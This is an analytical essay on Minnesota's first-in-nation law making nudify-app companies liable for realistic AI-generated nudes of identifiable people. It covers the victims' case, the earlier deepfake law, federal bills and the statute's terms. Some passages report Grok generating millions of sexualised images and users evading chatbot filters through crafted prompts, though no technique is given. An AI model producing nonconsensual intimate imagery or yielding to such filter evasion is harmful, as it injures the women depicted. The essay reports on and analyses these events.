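# Erin Maye Quade's case for holding the makers of nudify apps responsible

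## The Minnesota case behind the bill and the limits of existing law

Erin Maye Quade, a Democratic state senator from Apple Valley, Minnesota, is the Senate author of the first U.S. state law against nudify apps. A nudify app is a website, app or AI feature that turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic image or video of that person naked or in a sexual act. Laws on such pictures have mostly applied to the people who share them. Maye Quade wants the law to also cover the companies that offer the tools. She argues that existing law acts too late, that the harm is complete once the image exists, and that the company is best placed to prevent it. Her law took effect on 1 August 2026. A federal appeals court blocked it on 2 October while xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, pursues an appeal in its free-speech lawsuit.

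The nudification bill was Maye Quade's second on the problem. In 2023 she sponsored a Minnesota law against sharing sexual deepfakes. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI. Her criticism of the limits of existing law is therefore partly a criticism of her own work. Government Technology's *Minnesota May Ban Using AI to Make Explicit Images of Real People* reports that Eric Lucero, a Republican senator from St. Michael, joined her on both bills. Fortune (2023) reported a single Senate vote against the 2023 bill, from a Republican who wanted a higher civil penalty.

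### What happened to the women

The case that exposed those limits came to light in June 2024. CNBC published the fullest account, which Newsio republished. A woman whom CNBC calls Jenny found sexual images and videos of more than 80 women on the computer of her estranged husband, Ben. He had taken their faces from social media. She photographed the screen, and the women began to find out. Her pictures show his page on DeepSwap, a nudify site that charges $19.99 a month for premium features. The page displayed the women's faces in rows of eight, and clicking on a face opened a collection of sexual images that combined it with other women's naked bodies.

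Three of the women went public: Molly Kelley, a law student, Jessica Guistolise, a technology consultant, and Megan Hurley, a massage therapist. All three had known the man for years. Kelley testified at a hearing that he was her husband's best friend, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). One of the pictures of Guistolise was made from a family vacation photo. Kelley put the number of other victims at "about 80, 85" in The Star's *Minnesota considers blocking ‘nudify’ apps that use AI to make explicit images* (2025). She bought facial-recognition software to identify them so that she could warn them, and about half a dozen were still unidentified when CNBC reported the case.

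Kelley and Guistolise filed police reports, and Guistolise obtained a restraining order. Hurley contacted the FBI but never heard back. Kelley said that police told her to ask the man politely to stop, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Minnesota Senate bill targets websites where users create ‘deepfake’ porn videos* (2025). Ben admitted to CNBC that he had made the deepfakes, but Kelley told the network that "he did not break any laws that we're aware of."

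### The 2023 deepfake law, element by element

Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law has criminal and civil provisions. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives' summary of the act, both closely resemble the state's "revenge porn" statutes, which cover the sharing of real private images. The legislature kept the structure of those statutes and extended it to fakes.

The criminal half is section 617.262, which appears in the state code as the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*. A prosecutor has to prove five things, and the Minnesota case supplies four of them:

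- The item is a deepfake, meaning that a reasonable person would believe it shows the individual's real speech or conduct, and that its production depended substantially on technical means. Hurley and Kelley both described the images as highly realistic, and an AI site had produced them.
- It realistically presents someone else's intimate parts, or artificially generated ones, as those of the person depicted, or it shows that person in a sexual act. Ben's collection had faces on other women's nude bodies, and it had sexual acts.
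- The person is identifiable, either from the deepfake itself or from personal information displayed with it. Kelley recognised herself and several good friends.
- The accused knew, or reasonably should have known, that the person did not consent to the dissemination. The women had consented to nothing.
- The accused intentionally disseminated the deepfake. Dissemination means "distribution to one or more persons, other than the individual depicted", or publication in any publicly available medium. As far as the women knew, the files had never left Ben's computer.

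Making the images is not a crime without that last element, no matter how many a person makes. The offence is a gross misdemeanor, but the maximum penalty rises to three years in prison, a $5,000 fine or both if, for example, the offender posts the deepfake on a website, intends to harass the person shown, or wants to profit from sharing it.

The civil half, section 604.32, also depends on dissemination. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Cause of Action for Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake* (2025), the person depicted can sue someone who disseminated the deepfake knowing that she did not consent to its public dissemination. Showing that the sharer should have known is not enough, so on this point the civil claim is harder to prove than the crime. A plaintiff who wins can recover her financial losses, damages for mental anguish, the sharer's profits and her legal fees, plus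 up to $100,000 that the statute calls a civil penalty, although it goes to her and not to the state. The time limit for suing does not start to run until she discovers the dissemination, which helps a victim who eventually finds her picture online but not one who never does.

Another clause shows especially clearly that the legislature chose to regulate the sharing of deepfakes rather than their creation. In both halves of the law, the depicted person's consent to a deepfake's creation is no defense for sharing it. A woman can therefore sue over the sharing of an image she agreed to have made, but if an image is made without her consent, she has no claim until somebody shares it.

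Police told Kelley and the other women that they would have to prove someone had intentionally shared the images, according to FOX 9's *‘Nudified’ photos victimized Minnesota women who now hope for change*. "The burden is on us to show dissemination of these images," Kelley said in MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban*. She searched porn sites for the images. Hurley asked an ex-boyfriend and other male friends to take a screenshot if they ever came across images of her because, she told CNBC, "we'd be able to prove dissemination at that point."

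They found nothing. Hurley has nonetheless told lawmakers and reporters that the pictures of her are on the internet forever, and some news stories repeat this as fact. Her claim is better treated as a well-founded fear. DeepSwap's privacy policy provides for seven days of storage on servers in Ireland and then deletion, but the women cannot check whether the company follows it or whether anyone made copies.

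Other Minnesota laws did not cover the case. According to Route Fifty's *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), Kelley concluded that the revenge-porn statute did not apply because there was no sign of ill intent and the photos had not been made consensually. None of the women was a minor, so possessing the images was not a crime either.

Maye Quade reads the 2023 law in a way that would narrow the gap. She told the Star Tribune that website operators already break it when they send the finished nude back to the user, and that nobody has prosecuted one for this. The text partly supports her. The user is a person other than the individual depicted, so delivering the image to him looks like distribution, and maintaining a website for the purpose of disseminating the deepfake is one of the factors that raises the maximum sentence. But a prosecutor would have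 to show that the operator acted intentionally and at least should have known that the particular woman depicted had not agreed. Section 617.262 also shields online services from liability "solely as a result of content or information provided by another person." A site that generates the nude itself seems unlikely to qualify for that protection, since the user provided only a clothed photograph, but the question remains open without a prosecution. If Maye Quade is right, part of the problem with the 2023 law is that nobody enforces it against the sites. Even under her reading, the law would not cover Ben's conduct, since he received the images and, so far as anyone knows, passed them to no one.

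### The argument that the law comes too late

Kelley and several of the other women told Maye Quade their stories on a video call in August 2024. She later said she was "horrified" to learn that the law she had co-sponsored did not cover them. She defended it as a first step, saying that deepfake technology was moving fast and legislators had wanted something on the books. But she had come to think the law applied too late. "Once somebody has already done it, the harm has been caused," she told the Star Tribune, adding that the law should prevent that harm. Government Technology reported that she said at a February 2025 news conference, "The harm is not in the dissemination, it's in the creation."

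These claims are separate, so someone could think that sharing does nearly all the damage, and that a file on a private computer does little, and still agree with Maye Quade about timing. Sandi Johnson of RAINN, the country's largest anti-sexual-violence organisation, made that case to the Star Tribune, saying that removing the images becomes nearly impossible once they have spread. If so, a law that applies only once someone shares an image comes just as the victim is losing any real chance of getting it back. Such a law never applies if nobody shares the image or nobody can prove that it was shared.

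The Minnesota case leaves little doubt that a man could make sexual deepfakes of some 80 acquaintances without incurring any liability that the women, the police or a law student could identify. It does not show that the 2023 law was useless, because a penalty for sharing also works as a deterrent. As far as anyone knows, Ben did not share the deepfakes, but it is not known whether the law influenced him.

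Legislatures also have a reason for usually drawing the line at sharing. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Government Technology that people have a right to create erotic imagery for their own consumption, so lawmakers should focus on the harm from distribution. On that view, the law deliberately waits until an image is shared, to leave room for protected speech.

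Representative Drew Roach, a Republican, cast the only vote against the nudification bill in the Minnesota House. He wanted the state to pursue the perpetrators "with the full force of the law" instead of attacking software, Session Daily's *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin* reports. The bill's House sponsor, Jessica Hanson, answered that the law "is not strong enough to catch a lot of them." She was clearly right about Ben's case, where the law produced only a restraining order. But Roach could reply that the state should strengthen the law against the man who made the images. A legislature could punish the creation of a nonconsensual deepfake and leave the toolmaker alone. So the "too late" argument supports making the law apply earlier, but holding the company responsible requires a further argument.

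### What federal law adds

Congress has passed one law on nonconsensual intimate images, and a second bill is halfway through Congress. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images, including AI-generated ones. It also requires social media companies to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). That requirement took effect in May 2026. It helps someone who finds her own face in such an image on a platform, because she can get the post taken down without first winning a lawsuit.

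Removal still comes late, because the 48-hour clock starts only when the victim gives notice, and she has to find the image first. The attorney general's memorandum quotes Mallory Jones, whose Instagram photos a man turned into deepfakes and posted with her name on several porn sites. She didn't know about the posts for more than seven months, while they collected hundreds of thousands of views each. A 48-hour rule would not have helped her during that time. The act doesn't help Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley at all, because there is no known publication to punish and no post to remove. Hurley told a House committee in February 2026 that the act falls short because it still allows people to create the images, and that "there is no path to justice for us," according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*.

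The DEFIANCE Act would fit their situation more closely. It would let the person depicted sue in federal court for $150,000, or $250,000 if there is a link to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and the court could order the images deleted. She would have ten years to sue from the day she discovered the deepfake or from her eighteenth birthday, whichever is later. These terms come from Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), which tracks where members of Congress stand on the bill.

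Whether the act would have helped the Minnesota women depends on when it requires an intent to share. According to Semblen's summary, which cites the text that the Senate passed, anyone who knowingly made a deepfake without consent can be sued, and intent to share matters only for someone who merely possesses one. Roll Call's *Senate passes bill targeting nonconsensual deepfake images* reported instead that suits over production also require an intent to disclose. If Roll Call is right, the women would again have to prove something about dissemination, this time that it was intended. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026), from the bill's House sponsor, lists people who "knowingly produce, distribute, solicit and receive or possess with the intent to distribute" deepfakes, which fits Semblen's version more naturally. It also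 includes people who solicit and receive deepfakes, a category that Roll Call's report leaves out and that fairly describes the customers of a nudify site.

The DEFIANCE Act would probably give Kelley a claim against Ben as soon as he made the images, without her having to prove that he shared them. This weakens the "too late" argument somewhat, but she could still sue only after learning that the images existed, and she learned of them because Jenny happened to look at her husband's computer. She would also need to know whom to sue, and RAINN told Minnesota legislators that more than half of victims do not know who the perpetrator is.

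The act's effect on companies is less clear. Senator Richard Durbin, its sponsor, told the Senate that victims could use it to hold the social network X liable for images Grok produced there. But Riverfront Times says the bill covers individuals who make and distribute deepfakes and creates no liability for the platforms where people share them. Both could be right if a company that generates an image counts as its maker, which a court would have to decide.

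The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act without dissent on 13 January 2026, as it had passed a similar bill in 2024, but by early December the House had still not voted. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, returned to the Capitol on 17 November to press for a vote (CBS News, *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on*, 2026). Fight for the Future's *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before Congress adjourns.

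Maye Quade has said that a federal response would be better because the federal government can do more about companies based abroad, but she still pursued a state bill in Minnesota. FOX 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill* reports that she presented the nudification bill to a Senate committee in February 2025, and that legislators folded it into that year's public safety and judiciary omnibus bill but dropped it during negotiations between the two chambers. Hanson carried it in the House the following year as House File 1606. The House passed it 132–1 on 23 April 2026, the Senate passed it 65–0 on 29 April, and Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May.

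## The claim that the harm is done when the image is made

Government Technology reported that Maye Quade told a February 2025 news conference that the harm is in the creation of a nudified image, not in its dissemination. She added, "It's not the dissemination, it's the fact that it exists at all." Taken literally, these remarks go too far, because dissemination also does harm. Deepfakes of Mallory Jones spread across porn sites, and she would have been better off if the man who made them had kept them to himself. But Maye Quade only needs the weaker claim that making the image does harm even if it is never shared.

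Two different ideas could support the claim that the harm is done when the image is made. One is that making the image wrongs the woman it depicts, even if nobody except the maker ever sees it. The other is that making it exposes her to a risk that it will circulate, which she can neither check nor end. These ideas lead to different conclusions if a man makes an image and then destroys the only copy. If only the risk matters, she has lost little or nothing, but if making the image is a wrong in itself, deleting the file does not undo it.

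### Which claim Maye Quade is making

She has made both claims at different times, without separating them. "The fact that it exists at all" sounds like a claim that the image is a wrong in itself. So does a comparison she made in July 2025, in the CNBC article that Newsio republished. She called her bill the modern equivalent of laws against peeping through someone's window and taking explicit photos. A man who does that commits an offence even if he never shows anyone the photos. The comparison is imperfect because he sees the woman's actual body and learns something private about her, whereas a nudify app invents a body, so its user learns nothing private.

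On the day the Senate passed the bill, Maye Quade said the technology puts every Minnesotan "at risk of having non-consensual porn made of them", according to RAINN's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps* (2026). She was warning about the making of the porn rather than its spread.

Other remarks by Maye Quade fit better with the idea that the harm lies in the risk of circulation. At the bill's first Senate hearing, on 19 February 2025, she stressed that the pictures look "very, very real" and that children can make them of classmates and teachers (FOX 9, *‘Nudification’ fines in Minnesota eyed by lawmakers over privacy invasion*). Realism matters most when somebody other than the maker sees the picture. In FOX 9's *Nudificaton ban*, from the spring of 2026, she argued from the "devastating" consequences. She told the Star Tribune that the harm has been caused "once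 somebody has already done it", which is compatible with either idea. She has also called the technology "harmful by its very nature" (Insurance Journal, *Minnesota Bill Aims to Combat Sexually Explicit, AI-Generated Deepfakes*, 2025), which is a claim about the tool rather than any particular image.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office has been more definite, telling the court in August 2026 that "dignitary harm occurs at the moment of nudification". On its account, the woman is injured because the image shows intimate parts she did not choose to present to the world, whether or not she learns that someone has seen it.

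### What the women told the legislature

Kelley was six months pregnant when she found out about the images. She told a House committee in February 2026 that her doctors were worried about her and that she stopped going in to work because she was paranoid about where the images were. A year earlier, she had described sitting in meetings and wondering whether clients or coworkers had seen them. "It's the sword of Damocles over your head," she told The Minnesota Star Tribune. She wiped her social media and never announced the birth of her second child. In April 2026, nearly two years after she found out, she was still waiting for the images to surface, according to Route Fifty.

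Hurley missed two months of work, used up her savings and went into debt, partly because she was helping to identify and notify the other women. As a massage therapist, she no longer felt comfortable being alone at work, and she fears that a stranger could use a reverse image search on the pictures to find her workplace and show up there, the Minnesota House of Representatives reported.

For weeks, Guistolise was afraid to leave her house. She testified that when she goes out to dinner with her husband, she looks around and wonders "who knows that I am one of them?" She had to tell her employer's human resources staff about the images, and she expects to do the same at every future job because she does not know where they are.

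Suppose someone could have proved to the three women that Ben's computer had held the only copies and that he had erased them. Kelley could have gone back to her meetings, Guistolise would have had nothing to warn an employer about, and Hurley would not have had to fear the reverse image search. Most of the harm they described to the legislature came from not knowing where the images were, as we would expect if the risk argument is right.

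Some of the harm would have remained even with proof that the images had been deleted. Hurley said that it "broke me open to be violated in this way." Guistolise told CNBC that something inside her "fundamentally changed" when she first saw the images, and the discovery made her physically ill. All three had also learned that a trusted friend had done this to them.

The women's testimony complicates Maye Quade's claim about when the harm is done. Their distress began in June 2024, when they heard about the images, not when Ben made them. But they were in danger as soon as he made them, because he could have posted them at any time. To prevent both the danger and the distress, a law has to stop the images from being made.

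### Research on not knowing

The three witnesses are a small group who campaigned for the bill, but researchers have found a similar pattern elsewhere. For *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), Flynn, Eaton and colleagues interviewed 25 Australian adults over Zoom in June 2024. Fifteen of them, 11 women and 4 men, had been the targets of sexual deepfakes, and ten had been perpetrators. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average, and the researchers looked for recurring themes in the transcripts.

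The people targeted often described the fear of exposure as being as serious as having the images shared. "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out," said a woman whom the researchers call Kim. Another, Zara, said her anxiety came from the "constant potential" that someone would share the images. Several had become more guarded about sharing photos or withdrawn from social life, much as Kelley did.

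People could take part in the study if someone had made an image of them, shared one or threatened to do either, and Flynn and colleagues do not report those groups separately. Kim's case included messages to her mother and threats of violence. So the interviews are good evidence that uncertainty hurts people, but we cannot tell from them how badly it hurts someone whose image has not been shared and who has not been threatened.

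The interviews also offer a little evidence on whether people who make these images keep them private. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, an earlier article on what appear to be the same interviews, reports that all ten perpetrators had both made and shared images, although making one would have been enough to qualify for the study. Ten volunteers can't show how often people who make these images share them, and men who keep their images to themselves may be less likely to volunteer.

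Surveys of the people depicted similarly miss images that stay secret. In Steel's survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, which Flynn and colleagues cite, 36.3% said that someone had used AI to make sexual images of them without consent, and 33.2% reported that someone had shared such images. The closeness of these figures doesn't show that nearly every image gets shared, because sharing is one of the main ways a teenager would find out that an image exists. The totals are also uncertain, since a survey by the child-safety group Thorn found that only 6% of 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 had been targeted.

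### The right to make private erotic images

Rozenshtein, the law professor who wants lawmakers to focus on distribution, called deepfakes "a very serious problem" in the story that Government Technology republished. He disagrees with Maye Quade about where the problem lies because he thinks people have a right to make erotic images for their own use.

The objection that making the image does no harm by itself is stronger than it may sound. A man may fantasise about an acquaintance without asking her, or draw what he imagines, and few people want the state to inspect his drawings. If he makes the picture with an app and keeps it to himself, it is hard to say what he has done to her that he did not also do by fantasising or drawing. Once he shows it to someone, he has clearly done something to her, and the law can act then. A law against making the image would restrict people who will never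 harm anyone in order to stop the people who will.

Philosophers have examined this claim with a thought experiment that removes the risk of exposure. A man makes a sexual deepfake from a video that a woman posted publicly, knowing that she would object. The technology guarantees that she can never find out and that nobody can copy the file. Many people still feel that he has wronged her, but most of them don't think that a private fantasy about her is wrong, even though it also draws on material she made public. Anyone who holds both views needs to find a difference between the two cases other than the risk of exposure.

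One proposed answer is that a single private deepfake may be no worse than a fantasy, but the practice as a whole is wrong because mostly men do it to women and it helps reduce women to sexual objects. This would give Maye Quade a reason to act against a product that millions of people use, but it doesn't support what she actually said. It concedes Rozenshtein's point about the man on his own, and it treats women in general, rather than Molly Kelley, as the injured party.

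In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) argues that anyone who uses a person, her likeness or her photograph to create pornography needs her consent, and that without it she "is wronged by the creation". Benn distinguishes this from arguments about what pornography encourages its viewers to do, which don't rely on any connection between the image and the particular person in it.

This is the best support for the idea that making the image is wrong in itself, and it explains why identifiability matters. Rozenshtein's remark was about erotic imagery in general. A user who wants erotic images of invented people wrongs nobody on Benn's view, and the nudification law doesn't affect him because it covers only images of an identifiable individual. He would lose only the ability to use a particular woman's face without asking her. That is a much smaller loss, though still a loss if he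 has the right Rozenshtein describes.

Identifiability separates a deepfake from a fantasy, because a fantasy produces no image of anyone, but it does less to separate a deepfake from a drawing. A man who copies a woman's Facebook photo in pencil and draws her naked has also used her photograph and likeness, so his drawing seems wrong under Benn's principle too. Some readers will accept that, but others will conclude that the principle is too broad, at least as a basis for law. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, raises another problem by arguing that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge pornographic deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. If he is right, many supporters of the law need to explain why a fake nude calls for a special rule when a fake of the same woman robbing a shop does not.

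Realism is the more obvious difference from a drawing. People mistake deepfakes for records of what a woman did, which doesn't happen with an ordinary sketch. One woman in the Australian study, Taylor, found that a manager had followed a fake OnlyFans page in her name and assumed it was her side business. Another, Stella, received the images from a man who told her that no one else would know whether they were really her. Flynn and colleagues treat this burden of proving that an image is fake as a harm distinctive to deepfakes. But a picture can only deceive someone who sees it without knowing where it came from, and the man who made it knows it is fake. So realism makes exposure worse, but it is not evidence that a picture does any harm if it stays private.

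That leaves copying, which I think is where Rozenshtein's objection is weakest.

A nudified image is a file, so anyone who gets hold of it can make perfect copies for free, whereas a fantasy cannot leave the man's head and a drawing is a single object that he can burn. With most nudify apps, the image is not fully private even at the start, because a company's computers generate it and send it to the user. The attorney general's office argues that this delivery is itself a dissemination. A user who intends to keep the image to himself may still lose his laptop, fall out with the woman or change his mind. Some of the Australian perpetrators described acting on impulse, and one, John, said that he and others "didn't really assume that it was going to come back to her".

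Rozenshtein could answer that people often keep risky files about one another. A man may still have nude photos that a former girlfriend sent him, and Minnesota punishes him only if he shares them. But she chose to send them and could weigh the risk. Ben endangered the jobs, relationships and safety of Kelley, Hurley and Guistolise for his own gratification, and they could not refuse the risk, measure it or end it. This argument combines consent with the risk of copying, and it works even for someone who doubts that a perfectly secret image wrongs anybody. It does not cover an image that nobody could copy or discover, but no nudify app can guarantee such secrecy.

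The law's exemption for tools such as Photoshop, where making the image takes technical skill, suggests that the law is concerned with more than the wrong to each woman. A man who spends an evening making a convincing nude of Kelley in Photoshop has used her likeness just as surely, and his file is just as easy to copy. The law separates the tools by how easy they make the task. "It's the instantaneous, without human involvement, that should be banned," Kelley told FOX 9. Ease doesn't make any single image worse, but it helps explain how one man could make such images of some 80 women.

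If the harm begins when the image is made, the person who makes it is also an obvious target for the law. Ten days after Walz signed the nudification law, a senator introduced a bill against the nonconsensual "creation, possession, and dissemination" of nudified images. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5310* (2026) page lists no action on the bill after its first reading.

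## Why she puts the duty on companies, and how the law does it

A law against making the image would apply early enough to satisfy Maye Quade, but it might not hold the company behind the app responsible. She targets the company because it profits from the abuse, its one product equips many abusers, and it can switch the function off.

She already thought about online companies this way before the Minnesota case became public. In January 2024, at a hearing on a children's online safety bill, she said that nobody would let a company sell toys "anywhere adjacent to sexual abuse problems", yet people expected legislators to leave online products alone. FOX 9 reports that she was talking about Meta, not nudify apps. She later treated nudify apps, too, as unsafe products whose makers should be held responsible for them.

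The comparison with an unsafe toy is imperfect. The toy injures a child by accident during ordinary play, whereas a nudify app harms a woman because a customer chose to use it on her. This difference matters little for a site that exists to make fake nudes, since the harmful use is the ordinary use. Her law covers these sites, but it also covers general image generators, where the difference matters more because most users may want something else.

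Sandi Johnson of RAINN offered lawmakers a different comparison, saying that Minnesota targeted the chemicals used to make methamphetamine when the drug was ravaging communities and should now target the websites (her written testimony is in RAINN's *Protect Victims*). This comparison better accounts for the customer's choice to make the image, since the seller of an ingredient doesn't make the drug either. But making methamphetamine is itself a crime, so the comparison supports regulating both the supplier and the user, rather than the supplier alone.

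### Profit, scale and the off switch

After xAI sued in July 2026, Maye Quade said the law would hold accountable the "Big Tech corporations that profit off of image-based sexual abuse", as Ferguson reported in *Elon Musk's AI company is suing to block a new Minnesota law*. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 47 nudify apps in Apple's app store and 55 in Google's in January 2026. Together, the apps had more than 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue, and Apple and Google took a cut, according to Quartz's *As AI-generated sexual deepfakes spread at massive scale*.

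Profit makes it fairer to make the company pay for the damage, but it doesn't show that the company can prevent it. The law also applies whether or not the company makes a profit. In her statement on the bill's passage, quoted in FOX 9's *Minnesota Senate passes bipartisan AI ‘nudification’ ban, poised to become first-in-nation law*, Maye Quade complained of companies that offer the technology "for free online and in app stores."

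Her argument from scale is stronger, although the figures lawmakers heard need some care. RAINN told them that over 24 million users had used nudify apps in one month. The number comes from *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), a report by the network-analysis firm Graphika, which found that 34 providers' websites had received over 24 million unique visitors. Some visitors may have left without making anything, so this is not a count of abusers. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, ten of the top nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier.

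RAINN also cited an estimate that a single tool, which it did not name, produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The tool was Grok, and the estimate came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok made between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised, and that the researchers applied that share to all 4.6 million images from the period. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) gives a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

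Many users had asked Grok for bikinis, so the 3 million "sexualised" images were not all nudes. But if only one in a hundred was a realistic nude of a real person, Grok made 30,000 of them in 11 days. No police force could investigate that many, but the company could have stopped Grok from producing them. This is the best argument for Maye Quade's claim, made the day the Senate passed the bill, that requiring companies to act is the "only way to protect Minnesotans" (RAINN). The word "only" overstates her case, because prosecuting some users would deter others.

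Maye Quade argues that companies can turn off nudification and keep their other image-editing features. She told senators in February 2025 that users could still give people purple hair, but "you just can't make them naked." Her bill "simply requires" companies to turn the nudification functions off, she has said, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota sued over nudification law by Elon Musk-led AI company*. She also pointed out that most mainstream chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Meta AI, already refused to make sexually explicit images, Government Technology reported.

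For a dedicated nudify site, turning off the function means closing the business. A company like xAI has more to do, because a general image generator usually has no separate nudify function to remove. The same system draws a woman at the beach and a woman undressed, so the company has to block the second request with filters, which can fail. X said that it had restricted nonconsensual deepfakes, but users kept finding ways around the guardrails, according to Route Fifty. Eugene Volokh of the Hoover Institution told Ferguson that a company with state-of-the-art safeguards could still be liable "if something gets through." His reading fits the statute, which contains no exception for a company that made reasonable efforts.

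### What section 325E.91 requires

*Chapter 72*, passed by the Minnesota Legislature, puts the duty on anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They must not allow a user to access, download or use the service to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. The duty applies even if they don't intend the abuse or know about it, and even if the service doesn't specialise in nudes.

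The law's definition of "nudify" has two parts. First, the process must alter or generate an image to show an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable individual did not show. Second, the result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to that individual, so an obvious cartoon does not qualify.

A separate provision bars anyone from advertising or promoting a service that does these things. This matters because the sites need customers, and mainstream platforms help to find them. Indicator found that Meta had run at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudifying tools since 10 September 2025. The statute does not make clear whether a platform that sells ad space is itself advertising, or how a court would calculate a penalty, since the law sets penalties per access, download or use, not per ad.

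The prohibitions don't apply if the service requires the user's "technical skill" to nudify an image. The law defines technical skill as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment by a human who directs, shapes or controls the output.

The woman depicted can sue whoever violated the section. A court can award her up to three times her actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees, and order the violator to stop. Under the bill's text, she can't sue the man who made the image unless he also owns, controls or advertises the service, though some descriptions of the bill said she could. The law applies only to claims that arise on or after 1 August 2026, so Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley cannot sue under it over the images from 2024.

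The attorney general can also enforce the law and seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The money goes to services for crime victims.

The last substantive clause concerns Section 230, a federal law that generally protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Because of Section 230, a person defamed in a social media post can usually sue the author but not the platform. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford warned in 2025 that the Minnesota bill might conflict with it, Insurance Journal reported. The legislature later added the clause. Under this clause, the nudification law does not alter Section 230, and courts must interpret the nudification law consistently with federal law.

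The clause avoids a direct conflict but does not settle who provided the nude. As with the similar protection in the 2023 deepfake law, a site that generates the picture itself probably isn't covered. A platform that only hosts an image made elsewhere has a much stronger claim to protection.

### The same picture made two ways

Suppose a man in Duluth uploads a clothed photo of a coworker from Facebook to a one-click nudify app, which returns a convincing nude. The app's owner has broken the law by letting a user nudify an image of an identifiable person with a tool that takes no skill to use. If the coworker proves $20,000 in lost wages and distress, a court can award her up to $60,000, before any punitive damages. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 more for the one use. If the man does this to 80 women, and a court counts one use for each, the owner, not the man, faces a maximum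 penalty of $40 million.

Suppose he instead makes an identical picture by hand in an image editor, matching the skin tones and shadows himself. The result still meets the definition of a nudified image, and the coworker is no better off. But the editor's maker isn't liable to her, because the program required his technical skill. The man still hasn't broken any law unless he shares the picture.

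The exemption keeps the state from holding the maker of every drawing program responsible for what people draw. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026), filed the day before the law took effect, says the exemption limits the ban to tools that "automate the creation of images and videos." The exemption would probably not protect an image editor that added a one-click undressing feature, since using that feature takes no skill.

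A harder case is a user who gets past a chatbot's filters with a carefully written prompt. If that were the only way to nudify a photo with the chatbot, the company could argue that its service "requires" technical skill and is exempt. That reading would reward companies for good safeguards and reduce the problem Volokh describes. But a court might answer that the skill has to go into making the picture, not into defeating a filter, and a trick that anyone can copy from a web forum takes little individual skill.

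### How the text changed

The bill became narrower in most respects between introduction and passage. The table compares three versions: the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), the amended Senate text in the Minnesota Legislature's *S.F. No. 1119* (2025), and the final law.

| | As introduced, February 2025 | Senate version, April 2025 | Final law, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of "intimate part" | Section 604.32 | Section 609.341 | Section 609.341 |
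| Test for nudifying | New intimate part or realistic depiction | Both | Both |
| Penalty per access, download or use | At least $500,000 | At most $500,000 | At most $500,000 |
| Services covered | Any website, app, software or program | Services that create, generate or edit images | Any service, unless it requires the user's technical skill |
| Advertising ban | No | No | Yes |
| Section 230 clause | No | No | Yes |

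The first version set a minimum penalty of $500,000, so a general-purpose company with good filters would have owed at least that much for a single image that got past them. The final law makes $500,000 the maximum, so a court can impose a small penalty for a rare failure and a ruinous one on a site that sells fake nudes. Some news reports in 2026 still described the $500,000 as a minimum.

The new definition of "intimate part" made the bill broader. The old definition, in section 604.32, the civil half of the 2023 deepfake law, covers the genitals, pubic area, anus and female nipple. The new one, in section 609.341, comes from the state's sexual assault laws, where the term mostly concerns touching, and it also includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast. A fake that puts a fully dressed woman in a bikini would probably not have shown an intimate part under the old definition, but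 it may under the new one. The final law could therefore cover many more of the Grok images. xAI can also cite the new definition to support its claim that the law is too broad, and its complaint includes a fake picture of President Trump and his cabinet in swimsuits.

The Minnesota Legislature's *H. F. No. 1606*, the March 2026 House version of the bill, included the skill exemption, the advertising ban and the Section 230 clause. According to Route Fifty, RAINN consulted technology companies to avoid unintended effects on general products. Ferguson reports that some AI companies worked with lawmakers on the drafting and have not sued.

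### Why consent is no defence

None of these versions lets a company use the depicted person's consent as a defence. Maye Quade reportedly said this was intentional. It fits her view of the product, since a company has no easy way to check what the woman in an uploaded photo has agreed to. RAINN told lawmakers that, in one study, fewer than half of nudify apps asked about consent. If consent were a defence, every company could add a consent box to its site and then claim that users had lied when they ticked it.

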